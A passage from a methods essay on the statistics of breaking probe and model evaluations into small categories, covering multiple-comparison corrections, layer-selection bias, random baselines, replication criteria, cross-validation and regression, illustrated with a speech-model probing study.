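Sometimes it is best not to rank the categories at all. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, studied a language model that often failed to recognise two names for the same person when both were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Copying in internal states from a run with Latin spellings corrected 50% of the failures with Marathi prompts, 60% with Hindi prompts and 71% with English prompts. The test sets had only 12, 15 and 24 items respectively, so two more corrections in Marathi would have put it ahead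 of Hindi. The researchers treat these percentages as descriptive only.

### The winner usually does worse next time

In the example with 36 equal cells, a new test of the "best" category would give 80% on average, because its first score was high only by luck. If the categories really differ, the winner should keep part of its lead. A rough prediction is

expected new score = m + r × (old score − m), where r = τ² / (τ² + s²)

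Here *m* is the average over all cells, τ is the standard deviation of the cells' true accuracies, and *s* is the standard error of the cell's score. Suppose *m* is 80% and τ is 5 points. A cell with ten words has a standard error of about 12.6 points, so *r* is 0.14, and a score of 100% should fall to about 83%. A cell with 100 words has a standard error of 4 points, so *r* is 0.61, and a score of 90% should fall to about 86%. The cell that scored 90% therefore probably has the higher true accuracy. Partial pooling applies this adjustment to every cell.

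Statisticians call the inflation of a selected result the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) analyses it for medical trials in which researchers pick the subgroup that benefits most. Picking a subgroup that is clearly ahead adds almost no bias, but if several are nearly tied, the inflation is about as large as the ordinary error of the estimate. Small cells often count as nearly tied because their errors are larger than the true differences between them.

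A significance test on the same words can't independently confirm that a category is extreme, because the words that made it look extreme will also make the test come out significant.

### Thirty-six tests produce false positives

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no real difference. With 36 such tests, that makes 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%.

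Repeating the 36 tests on each of a network's 12 layers makes 432 tests, which give 21.6 false positives on average. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the false positives will often appear in several layers in a row and look like a consistent finding. Comparing every pair of cells on a single layer takes 630 tests and gives 31.5 false positives on average.

#### The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections

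The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive in the whole set at or below 5%, but Holm's can detect more real effects.

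The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%, if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The researcher finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of the *m* p-values is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, then counts the results with the *k* smallest p-values as significant.

Here are both methods on six p-values:

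| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | both |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | both |
| 0.026 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | neither |
| 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | neither |

Without a correction, five of the six would count as significant. Only the first would pass a Bonferroni correction. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 0.026 is slightly above its own threshold but still passes because a larger p-value, 0.030, passes.

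Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove many apparently significant results. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested six networks for analysing EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, to see whether pretraining helped after each network had been trained further on a task. The 95% interval for the gain or loss excluded zero in 9 of 30 combinations of network and data set. Only 5 of those results remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

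Results near the threshold can depend on trivial details. In Sadhu and colleagues' comparison with simple baselines, one area had an adjusted p-value of exactly 0.05. Computer rounding made it slightly smaller, so the area passed until the researchers repeated the calculation with exact fractions. It would still have passed under the usual definition of the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which counts a tie as a pass.

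#### What corrections cost in small cells

Suppose a probe's overall accuracy is 80%, and a researcher tests whether it is lower in a cell with ten words. Without a correction, a score of five or fewer correct is significant (p = 0.033). A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0014, so only a score of three or fewer is significant. If the probe's true accuracy in that cell is 50%, the correction reduces the chance of detecting the lower accuracy from 62% to 17%.

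A cell of this size can never show that the probe does better than 80%, because even ten out of ten has a p-value of 0.11 before any correction.

Larger samples can make up for the power lost to correcting for multiple comparisons. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 290 items per cell for a single comparison, but about 600 with a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons. Researchers can also make fewer comparisons by deciding in advance which ones matter.

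Corrections also depend on accurate p-values. In simulations of clinical prediction models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) finds that power falls sharply as subgroups become more specific. Its large-sample test is also poorly calibrated in very small subgroups, so the p-values there can be unreliable even after correction.

#### A correction for 1,600 probes

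Li and Kim faced this problem on a large scale. In one experiment, they fitted probes on each of 40 sets of sentences and tested them on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations for each of 25 models at each of three positions in the sentence. If there were nothing to find, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would give about 80 false positives per model at each position.

They applied Holm's correction to the comparisons with shuffled labels. A probe also had to exceed a 5% margin, which they chose by looking at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where a probe should detect nothing. Differences there ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%.

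The margin was probably as important as the correction. The 100 runs for each combination sample repeatedly from the same sentences, so averaging them gives a precise result for those sentences but doesn't show how much it would vary with new ones. With 400 test sentences per run, a lead of about 1.5 points could pass even a strict correction and still come from a quirk of the data set.

At the end of the sentence, between 7.8% and 94.4% of the combinations succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers used the final layer throughout, without searching for the best one. This probably lowered their accuracies, but it also meant they didn't have to correct for choosing among layers.

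### Choosing the best layer

Reporting the layer with the highest test score also selects an extreme. Jeon and colleagues compared this with choosing the layer on validation data, in 36 combinations of network and data set, half of them with untrained networks. Choosing on the test set raised the AUROC or accuracy by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of the 36 combinations, choosing on the test set made an intermediate layer look better than the output layer, even though the layer chosen on validation data was worse than the output layer.

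Only part of the 0.034 is inflation. The best test score is always at least as high as any other layer's, so the difference also includes cases where the validation data led to a poor choice of layer. In one combination, the layer chosen on validation data scored 0.139 below the output layer, on a test set with only four people. This shows that the choice was unreliable, but not that every intermediate layer was worse than the output layer.

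The effect can also be tiny. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model, and the highest score was 0.001 to 0.019 above that of a layer chosen on separate data. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the layers differ, so measuring it is better than assuming a standard figure.

If there is too little data for a validation set, the researcher can choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set, so that the choice can't bias the test results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by dividing the training data into five parts and keeping matched pairs together.

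#### Random directions that score 0.71

Even when the layer is chosen on separate data, a probe's score needs a suitable baseline. Sadhu and colleagues replaced their probe's weights with random numbers, so that it measured each vector along a random direction. They then chose the best of 17 layers on validation data, just as they had for the real probe, and scored it on test data. The random directions had an average AUROC of 0.71, which rose to 0.77 with a larger search.

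They repeated the experiment on two unrelated tasks, detecting false statements and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65 when the researchers chose the best layer, and between 0.49 and 0.51 when they didn't.

More data did not remove the effect. If it came from sampling noise, it would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but that curve fitted very badly, while a curve that levels off about 0.09 above chance fitted well. On film reviews, the average was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs.

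This is probably because a random direction carries some information. If two classes differ in many of a vector's numbers, almost any direction will separate them a little, one way or the other. Suppose the true AUROC of a random direction is 0.6 at half of the layers and 0.4 at the rest. The average is 0.5, but a researcher who picks the best layer will get 0.6 on both the validation data and new data. A larger test set would measure the 0.6 more precisely but wouldn't bring it down to 0.5.

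The real probe's AUROC of 0.952 is still far above the 0.71 baseline, but weaker results are less convincing against it. Sadhu and colleagues also tested a direction associated with the model's refusals, fitted without compliance labels. It averaged 0.863 but was significantly better than random directions with the same search in only six to eight of the 20 areas. Comparing each area with 0.5 would have made the direction look useful in many more.

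### Beating chance or beating a random network

The usual way to test a probe against chance is to shuffle the labels, fit the probe again and repeat this many times. If *B* is the number of repeats, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 500 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.002. That is enough for one test, but a Bonferroni correction over 36 cells needs at least 719 shuffles.

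Random baselines can also have different spreads. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that shuffled labels and random directions gave similar average scores but differed more in how widely the scores varied. The same lead over the average may therefore be unusual against one baseline and ordinary against the other.

A probe can beat shuffled labels without showing anything about what the network learned. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters predicted which prompts would lead to an unusual kind of response. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.85, higher than with any of 200 shuffled sets of labels. But a probe on a much smaller model, which never gave such responses, reached 0.72 on the same prompts. The two groups of prompts differed in ways that any competent model could represent, such as how ambiguous they were.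 Only the larger model's lead of about 14 points could reflect something specific to it, and some of that lead may arise because it represents the prompts in more detail.

#### The dead salmon

A randomised network is a more demanding baseline. It has the same structure as the real one but random weights, so it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using such baselines routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

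The paper reproduces this mistake with a BERT model that has random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested many summary measures at each layer for correlation with sentiment. Some had p-values below 0.05. With 20 measures on each of 12 layers, for example, we would expect 12 such results by chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove them.

But a probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss because random layers scramble the input without destroying all of its information. A review containing "awful" still gets a different vector from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. A larger sample would only make the result clearer.

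The researchers therefore ran three probing tasks on two trained models, BERT and Pythia 160M, and compared each result with those from 100 randomised versions of the same model:

| Task | Data | Layers that beat chance | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in BERT | 1,000 sentences | all | none |
| Part of speech in BERT | 500 sentences | all | middle layers only |
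| Location of places in Pythia 160M | place names | all | final layers |

One test on the location task randomised the layers but kept the trained vectors that the model assigns to tokens at the start. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

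With 1,000 sentences and one averaged vector per sentence, this test couldn't distinguish what BERT had learned from what was already in the words, so the results don't rule out that BERT has information about sentiment. BERT's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might detect it. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A Holm correction over 12 layers requires the smallest p-value to be 0.0042 or lower, so no layer could pass, however well it did.

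The part-of-speech result also depends on how the researcher splits the data. A random network isn't trained to give different nouns similar vectors, so its probe has to rely mostly on words from the probe's training set. If the test set contained only new words, the random network's score should fall close to chance, though shared word fragments and neighbouring words could still help the probe. More of BERT's layers might then score higher than the random network.

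One random network is not enough for a comparison with a trained one. Jeon and colleagues found that two random versions of the same EEG network differed by 0.030 on average, and by as much as 0.115. On both sleep and emotion data, the random version did at least as well as the trained one for three of the six networks. Because random versions can differ this much, some of those results could easily change with another random version.

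Each category in a breakdown needs its own baseline. Suppose a trained network scores 95% on common nouns and 85% on rare verbs, while random networks average 93% and 60%. Common nouns have the higher score, but training added only 2 points for them, compared with 25 for rare verbs.

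## When does a small test set confirm a result from a larger one?

Gauthier and colleagues repeated their analysis on the five held-out hours of speech and concluded that it replicated their main results in general pattern and, where they could measure it, in the numbers. Whether they were right depends on what counts as replication, and researchers have no agreed standard for that. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 measures, each suited to a different question.

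### Four criteria for agreement

Suppose a probe is 10 percentage points more accurate on nouns than on verbs in a large data set, with a standard error of 1 point. A researcher who measures the same gap on a held-out set could apply any of these criteria:

- Same direction: nouns score higher again.
- Significance: the held-out gap is also significantly above zero.
- Original inside the new interval: the 95% confidence interval for the held-out gap contains 10.
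- Equivalence: the two gaps are too similar for any remaining difference to matter. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the gaps has to lie within it.

The criteria often disagree, as these four possible results show:

| Held-out gap (standard error) | 95% interval | Same direction | Significant | Contains 10 | Equivalent within 5 points |
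|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (2) | 5 to 13 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 (1.5) | 1 to 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 12 (14) | −15 to 39 | yes | no | yes | no |
| −2 (7) | −16 to 12 | no | no | yes | no |

In the last row, the probe did better on verbs, but the result still passes the interval criterion.

The choice of criterion matters just as much with real data. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated experiments from well-known cancer papers. Of the positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, 79% went in the same direction when repeated, but only 43% were also statistically significant. The confidence interval from the repeat experiment contained the original effect in 18% of cases.

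They also pooled each original result with its repeat, and the combined effect was significant in 62% of cases. Checking significance this way is useless for a small held-out set. If the gap is 10 points in the large set and zero in the held-out set, with standard errors of 1 and 14, the pooled gap is still about 9.9 points and highly significant.

### Significant in one set but not in the other

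A result that is significant in the large set but not in the small one may be just as strong in both, and the same caution applies to comparing two gaps in a breakdown. Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point about statistical comparisons in general in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Gelman's blog post with almost the same title gives an example with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it is far from significant.

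Even a large change in the p-value can be due to chance. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, points out that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to results 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If two runs of the same experiment gave these p-values, their results would differ by only 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

To find out whether the two sets disagree, the researcher has to test the difference directly:

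z = (large-set effect − held-out effect) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose the noun–verb gap is 10 points in the large set (standard error 1) and 5 points in the held-out set (standard error 5). The held-out gap isn't significantly different from zero, but it doesn't contradict the original result either, because *z* for the difference between the two gaps is only 5/5.1, or about 1.

A non-significant difference between the two results doesn't show that they agree, because the test for a difference has even less power than the held-out test alone. Hedges and Schauer conclude that a single replication can't give a clear answer unless both studies have unusually high power, such as 98%. Lakens, in *Replication Studies*, suggests combining the two tests. A result counts as replicated if it is significant again and does not differ significantly from the original, and as not replicated if it is not significant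 and does differ significantly. Any other combination is inconclusive, and most small test sets will produce one of these.

### Why a wide interval is weak confirmation

A held-out interval from −15 to 39 contains the original gap of 10, but it also contains zero, 30 and a modest advantage for verbs. A good way to judge such a result is to ask how often it would have passed if the original finding were wrong. These are the approximate chances of passing each criterion if the true gap is 10 points or zero:

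| Criterion | 20 nouns and 20 verbs: gap 10 / gap 0 | 300 nouns and 300 verbs: gap 10 / gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 76% / 50% | over 99% / 50% |
| Significant in the same direction | 11% / 2.5% | 81% / 2.5% |
| Interval contains 10 | 95% / 89% | 95% / 18% |
| Equivalent within 5 points | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With 20 words of each kind, the confidence interval will contain the original gap 89% of the time even if there is no gap, so finding the original gap inside the interval is almost no evidence for it. A statistically significant result is better evidence, but a test this small will usually fail to detect a real gap. Even 300 words of each kind are too few to show equivalence. A good chance of showing it would take about 1,900 of each.

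Agreement in direction is weak evidence for one contrast, but agreement across several can be stronger. If ten independent contrasts all go the same way as in the large set, the probability of this happening by luck is about one in 1,000. Cells in a breakdown usually share words, however, so ten matching cells may be much weaker evidence than ten matching independent contrasts.

#### Small telescopes

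A held-out set can also be too small to refute a finding. *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) proposed a way to distinguish failed replications that are merely noisy from those that are evidence against the original. The researcher calculates the effect size that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. If the new result is significantly smaller than that, the original study was probably too small to have detected the effect.

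In an example from Lakens, the original study had 30 people in each of two groups and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. A study of that size has a 33% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4. A replication with 100 people per group found no difference, and its 95% interval excluded anything above about 0.28. The original fails the test because 0.28 is below 0.4. Lakens notes that the 33% is arbitrary and that testing against the smallest effect that matters would be better, if researchers can agree on one.

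Simonsohn (2016), in *The 90x75x50 heuristic*, recommends collecting 2.5 times as much data for the replication as for the original. This gives about an 80% chance of reaching this verdict if there is no real effect. A held-out set is usually much smaller than the original. If it is a sixteenth of the size, the chance falls to about 10%, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the effect is real.

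### What the speech study's held-out numbers imply

Gauthier and colleagues reported two significance tests on the held-out speech. The *t* statistic is a difference divided by its standard error:

| Contrast | 100 hours | 5 held-out hours |
|---|---|---|
| Word probe better than Wav2Vec | t = 4.43, p < 0.00001 | t = 2.00, p = 0.048 |
| Nouns better than verbs, with the word probe | t = 4.01, p < 0.0001 | t = 2.89, p = 0.006 |

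Both contrasts pass the first two criteria. The first contrast's p-value is close to the threshold, but the researchers had good reason to expect the direction of the effect, and a one-sided test would halve the p-value to 0.024. Both contrasts also remain significant after Holm's correction for two tests.

#### How many words were there?

The p-value for a given *t* depends on how many items the test compares, so we can estimate the number of items from *t* and the p-value. The held-out results imply very roughly 100 items in the first test and 50 in the second. This would fit about 50 word pairs, such as heart/hearts, if the first test scored each pair with both sets of vectors and the second used only the word probe's vectors.

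These numbers make it more likely that the researchers dropped or lowered the minimum of five occurrences for these tests. This is still an inference, because they mention the minimum only as an example of how sparse the data is and don't say which filter the tests used. Their public code should show which one they used.

The items may have been analogies instead of words. The evidence would then be much weaker than the p-values suggest, because seven nouns and three verbs would be enough to form 48 analogies within the two categories. But for their more detailed plots of the main results, Gauthier and colleagues averaged the analogies for each target word pair before estimating the uncertainty, so they may have averaged them here too.

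#### How closely do the effects match?

If the tests used word pairs, the *t* values can be converted into effect sizes. The word probe's lead over Wav2Vec was about 0.22 standard deviations on the 805 pairs in the 100 hours and about 0.40 on the 50 or so held-out pairs. The held-out interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.79, which includes the original effect but also effects close to zero and effects more than three times as large. The held-out data therefore supports the direction of the lead but gives little information about its size.

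A lead of 0.22 would have had only about a 20% chance of being significant with 50 pairs. The researchers may have been lucky, or the lead may really be larger for the words in the held-out set, which are probably more common than the rest.

The two sets of ranks may not be comparable either. The captions for the main and held-out breakdowns give the same chance level, an average rank of 94,306, but the held-out set has only about 53,000 word occurrences. Either the number was left over from the main figure, or the researchers ranked the held-out predictions against a longer list that included other speech. If they used only held-out speech, the list was about a sixth as long as in the main analysis, so an equally good prediction would tend to get a better rank. A fairer comparison would repeat the 100-hour analysis with the same words, number of occurrences and list length.

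The held-out recordings contain mostly familiar words, so a probe that does badly on a few of the 52 verbs may do badly on them again. The held-out result for nouns and verbs is therefore better evidence about new speakers than about English verbs in general.

### What remained unconfirmed

The study's central claim is that the word probe is less sensitive than Wav2Vec to grammar and to the pronunciation of the ending. On the 100 hours, Wav2Vec dropped far more places than the word probe when an analogy mixed nouns and verbs. Confirming this on the held-out data would require a test of the difference between those two drops. Gauthier and colleagues plotted the noun and verb results for that data, but the two tests they reported compare overall performance, and the word probe could be better at everything while being just as sensitive to grammar as Wav2Vec.

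The breakdown by ending is even less certain. Some of its held-out cells are empty, and the researchers report no tests for the others. Even the 100 hours may not have been enough for a formal test of all 36 cells. The researchers describe a regression with two inflections and three endings, which should have 36 terms besides word frequency. Their published table has only 16, as it would with two endings, and its ending terms all concern [s]. The regression apparently compared [s] with [z] and left out [ɪz].

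The held-out version of the forced choice between words such as "bays" and "base" showed a similar preference for the word that follows the rule. The match is qualitative, with no reported significance test. The held-out version also probably used fewer than the original 35 sets of words, since some sets require rare words such as "hearse" and "deuce".

Gauthier and colleagues did not report a held-out version of the test with false friends, such as though/those. Some of these words are very common, so this might have been one of the easier results to check. They did repeat the main analysis with vectors for individual sounds instead of whole words, and the results held up. That makes it less likely that their way of averaging put Wav2Vec at a disadvantage, but it doesn't replace a test on new speech.

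### Was it reasonable to report results on seen data?

Wav2Vec and the word probe had both trained on the 100 hours. Gauthier and colleagues still put the results from those hours in the main text and the held-out results in an appendix, because only the larger set had enough words for the breakdown.

The researchers also have a good answer to the objection that they tested on the training data, because neither model was trained to solve analogies. The word probe learned to separate "shirt" from "shirts" and "cheese" from "cheeses", but nothing in its training rewarded it for making the two differences similar. The researchers chose its settings on separate validation data, based on how well its vectors identified words. It also had only 24,576 weights for roughly 18 million frames of audio, which limited its ability to memorise individual recordings. Simple overfitting therefore does not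 easily explain why the analogies worked.

The word probe's lead over Wav2Vec is harder to interpret, because the probe's training pulled together the same occurrences that the researchers later used to score the analogies. If all the occurrences of "cheeses" are close together and far from other words, a prediction that lands nearby will get an excellent rank. Tighter clusters can therefore improve the score even if the ending is represented no more consistently than before.

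Another of the study's experiments gives an idea of how much this matters. The researchers solved analogies within a single pair of words, for example by using the difference between some recordings of "shirt" and "shirts" to predict other recordings of "shirts". Nothing has to carry over from one word to another here, so the score mostly reflects how tightly each word's occurrences cluster:

| Average rank on the 100 hours | Wav2Vec | Word probe |
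|---|---|---|
| Nouns, same word | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Nouns, different words | 6.7 | 1 |
| Verbs, same word | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Verbs, different words | 37 | 7.9 |

For nouns, the word probe's lead is at least as large within a single word as between words, so tighter clusters could explain most of it. For verbs, the lead is about 1 place within a word and 29 between words, so tighter clusters explain much less of it.

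Some of this tightening should carry over to new recordings, since the probe was designed to produce it, but we can't tell how much from the 100 hours. The lead over Wav2Vec therefore most needed held-out confirmation, but its confirmation was the weaker of the two, at p = 0.048. The researchers could have reported the overall comparisons from the held-out speech in the main text and used the 100 hours only for the breakdown, labelled as exploratory.

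## Can reusing or pooling the data make a breakdown reliable?

A researcher who can't collect more data may still get more out of the existing data. Cross-validation uses every item for testing. Merging, regression and partial pooling use data from larger cells to help estimate results for small ones. This makes the small cells' estimates steadier, but also makes them depend on assumptions about how similar the cells are.

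### Cross-validation

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the items into five equal parts, or folds, fits a probe on four and tests it on the fifth. Repeating this with each fold as the test set gives one prediction for every item, from a probe that was not trained on that item. If a probe is about 80% accurate on a set of 100 verbs, its score on a single test set of 20 has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. Testing all 100 reduces this to about 4 points.

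#### Keeping lemmas together

If a probe could memorise words, all forms of a word have to stay in the same fold. This is harder when each item involves two words. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise six relations between nouns, such as opposites ("day" and "night") or a whole and its part ("body" and "leg"). They cite an earlier study in which a probe for one such relation was over 90% accurate when it had trained on one of the two words, but under 60% when both were new.

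They therefore divided the lemmas, rather than the pairs, into four folds. They trained a probe only on pairs with both lemmas in the training folds and tested it only on pairs with both in the test fold. They had to discard any pair with one lemma in the training folds and the other in the test fold.

This rule excludes many pairs from each round. If lemmas are randomly assigned to four equal folds, a pair has a 9/16 chance of being available for training in a given round, a 1/16 chance of being a test item and a 6/16 chance of being discarded. Over all four rounds, only a quarter of the pairs become test items. Cao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times with new folds, which gives each pair a 94% chance of being a test item at least once.

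The problem is worst for opposites, the smallest category. The data contained 95,066 opposite pairs of occurrences, but these came from only 125 pairs of lemmas. A test fold would contain about eight of those lemma pairs on average. The best F1 scores for opposites were 0.16 for fastText and 0.15 for the language model LLaMA, after subtracting what a probe achieved on random vectors. F1 combines the share of the probe's "opposite" answers that are right with the share of the opposites it finds. With so few lemma pairs, we can't tell which of the two is better.

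#### Choosing settings with nested folds

Cross-validation scores are too high if the researcher uses them to choose the layer and then reports the winner's score. Nested folds avoid this by repeating the procedure inside each training set. With 100 words and five outer folds:

1. Set aside 20 words as the test fold.
2. Divide the other 80 into four inner folds, and use cross-validation on them to score every layer.
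3. Choose the best layer, refit the probe on all 80 words and test it on the 20.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds.

For 12 layers, this requires training 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 probes to choose the layers and five more for the final tests, which takes little compute if the probes are linear. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the result is an estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, not for any one layer.

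Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler rotation for checking whether two setups perform the same. They divide the data into six folds and in each run use one for validation, the next for testing and the other four for training. Each item is used once for testing and once for validation. This needs only one probe per layer in each run, but a sixth of a small data set may be too little to choose a layer well.

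#### Why the error bars are too narrow

Calculating a standard error from the spread of the five fold scores treats them as independent, but any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their items. If those shared items happen to be unrepresentative, all five probes will be affected in a similar way.

Suppose each of *k* fold scores has variance *v*, and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

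v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The usual calculation from their spread gives, on average, only

v(1 − ρ) / k

With five folds and ρ = 0.2, the true variance is 1.8/0.8, or 2.25, times the calculated one, so the error bars should be 1.5 times as long. You can't estimate ρ from the fold scores, because an error that moves all five scores together doesn't change the spread between them.

Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve this either. It averages out the effect of how the items happened to be divided, but every repeat uses the same items. Cao and colleagues compared models with permutation tests that treated the ten repeats as data points, so more repeats would have produced smaller p-values without adding any words to the data.

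Their tests also have the opposite problem. Swapping two models' scores within each of ten repeats gives only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements, so the p-value can't be below about 0.001. If they used only the ten repeats, as they describe, no difference between two models could have been significant, because their threshold after correcting for 120 tests was 0.00008.

#### Cross-validating the speech study

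Gauthier and colleagues could have used cross-validation to get far more held-out speech. They could have divided the 251 readers in the 100 hours into five groups, fitted the word probe on four and solved the analogies on the fifth. A word with 50 occurrences in the 100 hours would average 10 per group and have a 97% chance of reaching the minimum of five in any one group, compared with 11% in the five-hour test set.

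The analogies would have to stay within one group of readers. The word probe's training depends only on the angles between its vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. Five separately trained probes could therefore end up with five different rotations, and subtracting one probe's vector for "shirt" from another's vector for "shirts" would be meaningless.

Five full searches for the best settings for layer 8 would take about 60 hours on one graphics processor, which is manageable, since the researchers' search took about 12 hours per layer. But the recordings would be new only to the word probe, because Wav2Vec was trained on all of them. The cell for predicting one [ɪz] verb from another would also still depend on "arise" and "possess".

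### Merging categories

Combining similar cells gives fewer cells with more data in each. The speech researchers presented their main results this way. They ignored how the ending is pronounced, which reduced their 36 cells to four: nouns predicting nouns, nouns predicting verbs, verbs predicting nouns, and verbs predicting verbs.

Including more verbs can make much smaller differences detectable. Suppose a noun–verb probe is 80% accurate on the 753 nouns. If we test it on only the 12 verbs that take [s], its accuracy on verbs would have to be about 40 points lower for us to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If we test it on all 52 verbs, a difference of about 20 points would be enough.

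Researchers sometimes merge groups that are too small to report. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice in studies of whether AI systems work equally well for different people. One of its test sets had 5,000 hospital patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Analysts often drop such groups or combine them under "other", but the people in "other" may have little in common, in which case an average describes none of them well.

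#### Opposite effects cancel out

Suppose a probe has these accuracies, with 40 words in each cell:

| | [z] | [s] | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Verbs | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The merged results suggest that the probe does equally well on nouns and verbs, but there is a 20-point gap for each ending.

Merging can also create a difference between groups that have different mixes of endings. Suppose the probe gets 90% of [z] words and 60% of [s] words right, whether they are nouns or verbs. If 80% of the verbs and 50% of the nouns end in [z], and the rest end in [s], the probe scores 84% on verbs and 75% on nouns. Weighting the endings equally in both groups removes this false gap, but gives the smallest cells more influence on the result.

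In the speech study, merging hides how much worse Wav2Vec often did when the two endings in an analogy sounded different, because the merged verb-to-noun average includes both matching and mismatched endings.

It is best to decide which cells to merge before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to merge cells because their scores look similar, which makes the remaining differences look clearer than they are.

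### Regression over all the items

Regression keeps the categories separate but analyses all the items together. Gauthier and colleagues fitted this model to the results of individual analogies:

rank ~ source ending × source inflection × target ending × target inflection + source frequency + target frequency

The source is the pair that supplies the difference, such as shirt/shirts, and the target is the pair to complete. "Inflection" is whether the form is a plural noun or a third-person verb. The × signs mean that the software includes each factor and all of their combinations. The frequencies are logarithms of how common the words are in blogs and on Twitter.

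The model starts from a baseline cell, apparently a [z] noun predicting another [z] noun, and adds a number for each way in which an analogy differs from it. For Wav2Vec, the baseline was 0.53. A verb as the target added 7.53 places, a verb as the source added 0.07, and having both subtracted 5.17. That last number is an interaction, an effect that appears only when two or more conditions occur together. Adding up the published terms gives the following predicted ranks for [z] words, with both frequency terms set to zero:

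| Source and target | Wav2Vec | Word probe |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to noun | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Noun to verb | 8.06 | 0.15 |
| Verb to noun | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Verb to verb | 2.96 | 0.16 |

These figures differ from the average ranks in the study's main results because the regression adjusts for word frequency and apparently leaves out words with [ɪz]. Each unit of log frequency improved the target word's rank by 1.05 places for Wav2Vec, but made almost no difference for the word probe. Without this adjustment, a comparison of averages could mistake an effect of frequency for a difference between cells if one cell has more common words than another.

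Gauthier and colleagues used the size of the interactions, ignoring sign, to measure how sensitive each set of vectors was to grammar and sound. All 11 interactions were smaller for the word probe, which supports their main claim, but the published table gives no standard errors. Noise alone makes such sizes larger than zero, and Wav2Vec's ranks were much worse on average and probably noisier. The largest interaction dropped sharply, from 5.17 to 0.13, but the four-way interaction's drop from 0.46 to 0.31 could easily be noise.

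#### What regression can't add

A model that includes every combination has 16 terms for 16 cells, so it can match each cell's average exactly, apart from the adjustment for frequency. The estimate for a cell with two verbs is therefore about as uncertain as it was before.

To use data from other cells when estimating one cell, the researcher has to leave some interactions out of the model. If the model has no interactions, seven numbers describe all 36 cells: a baseline, one number for whether the source is a verb, one for whether the target is a verb, and two each for the source and target endings. The model can then predict the result even for an empty cell.

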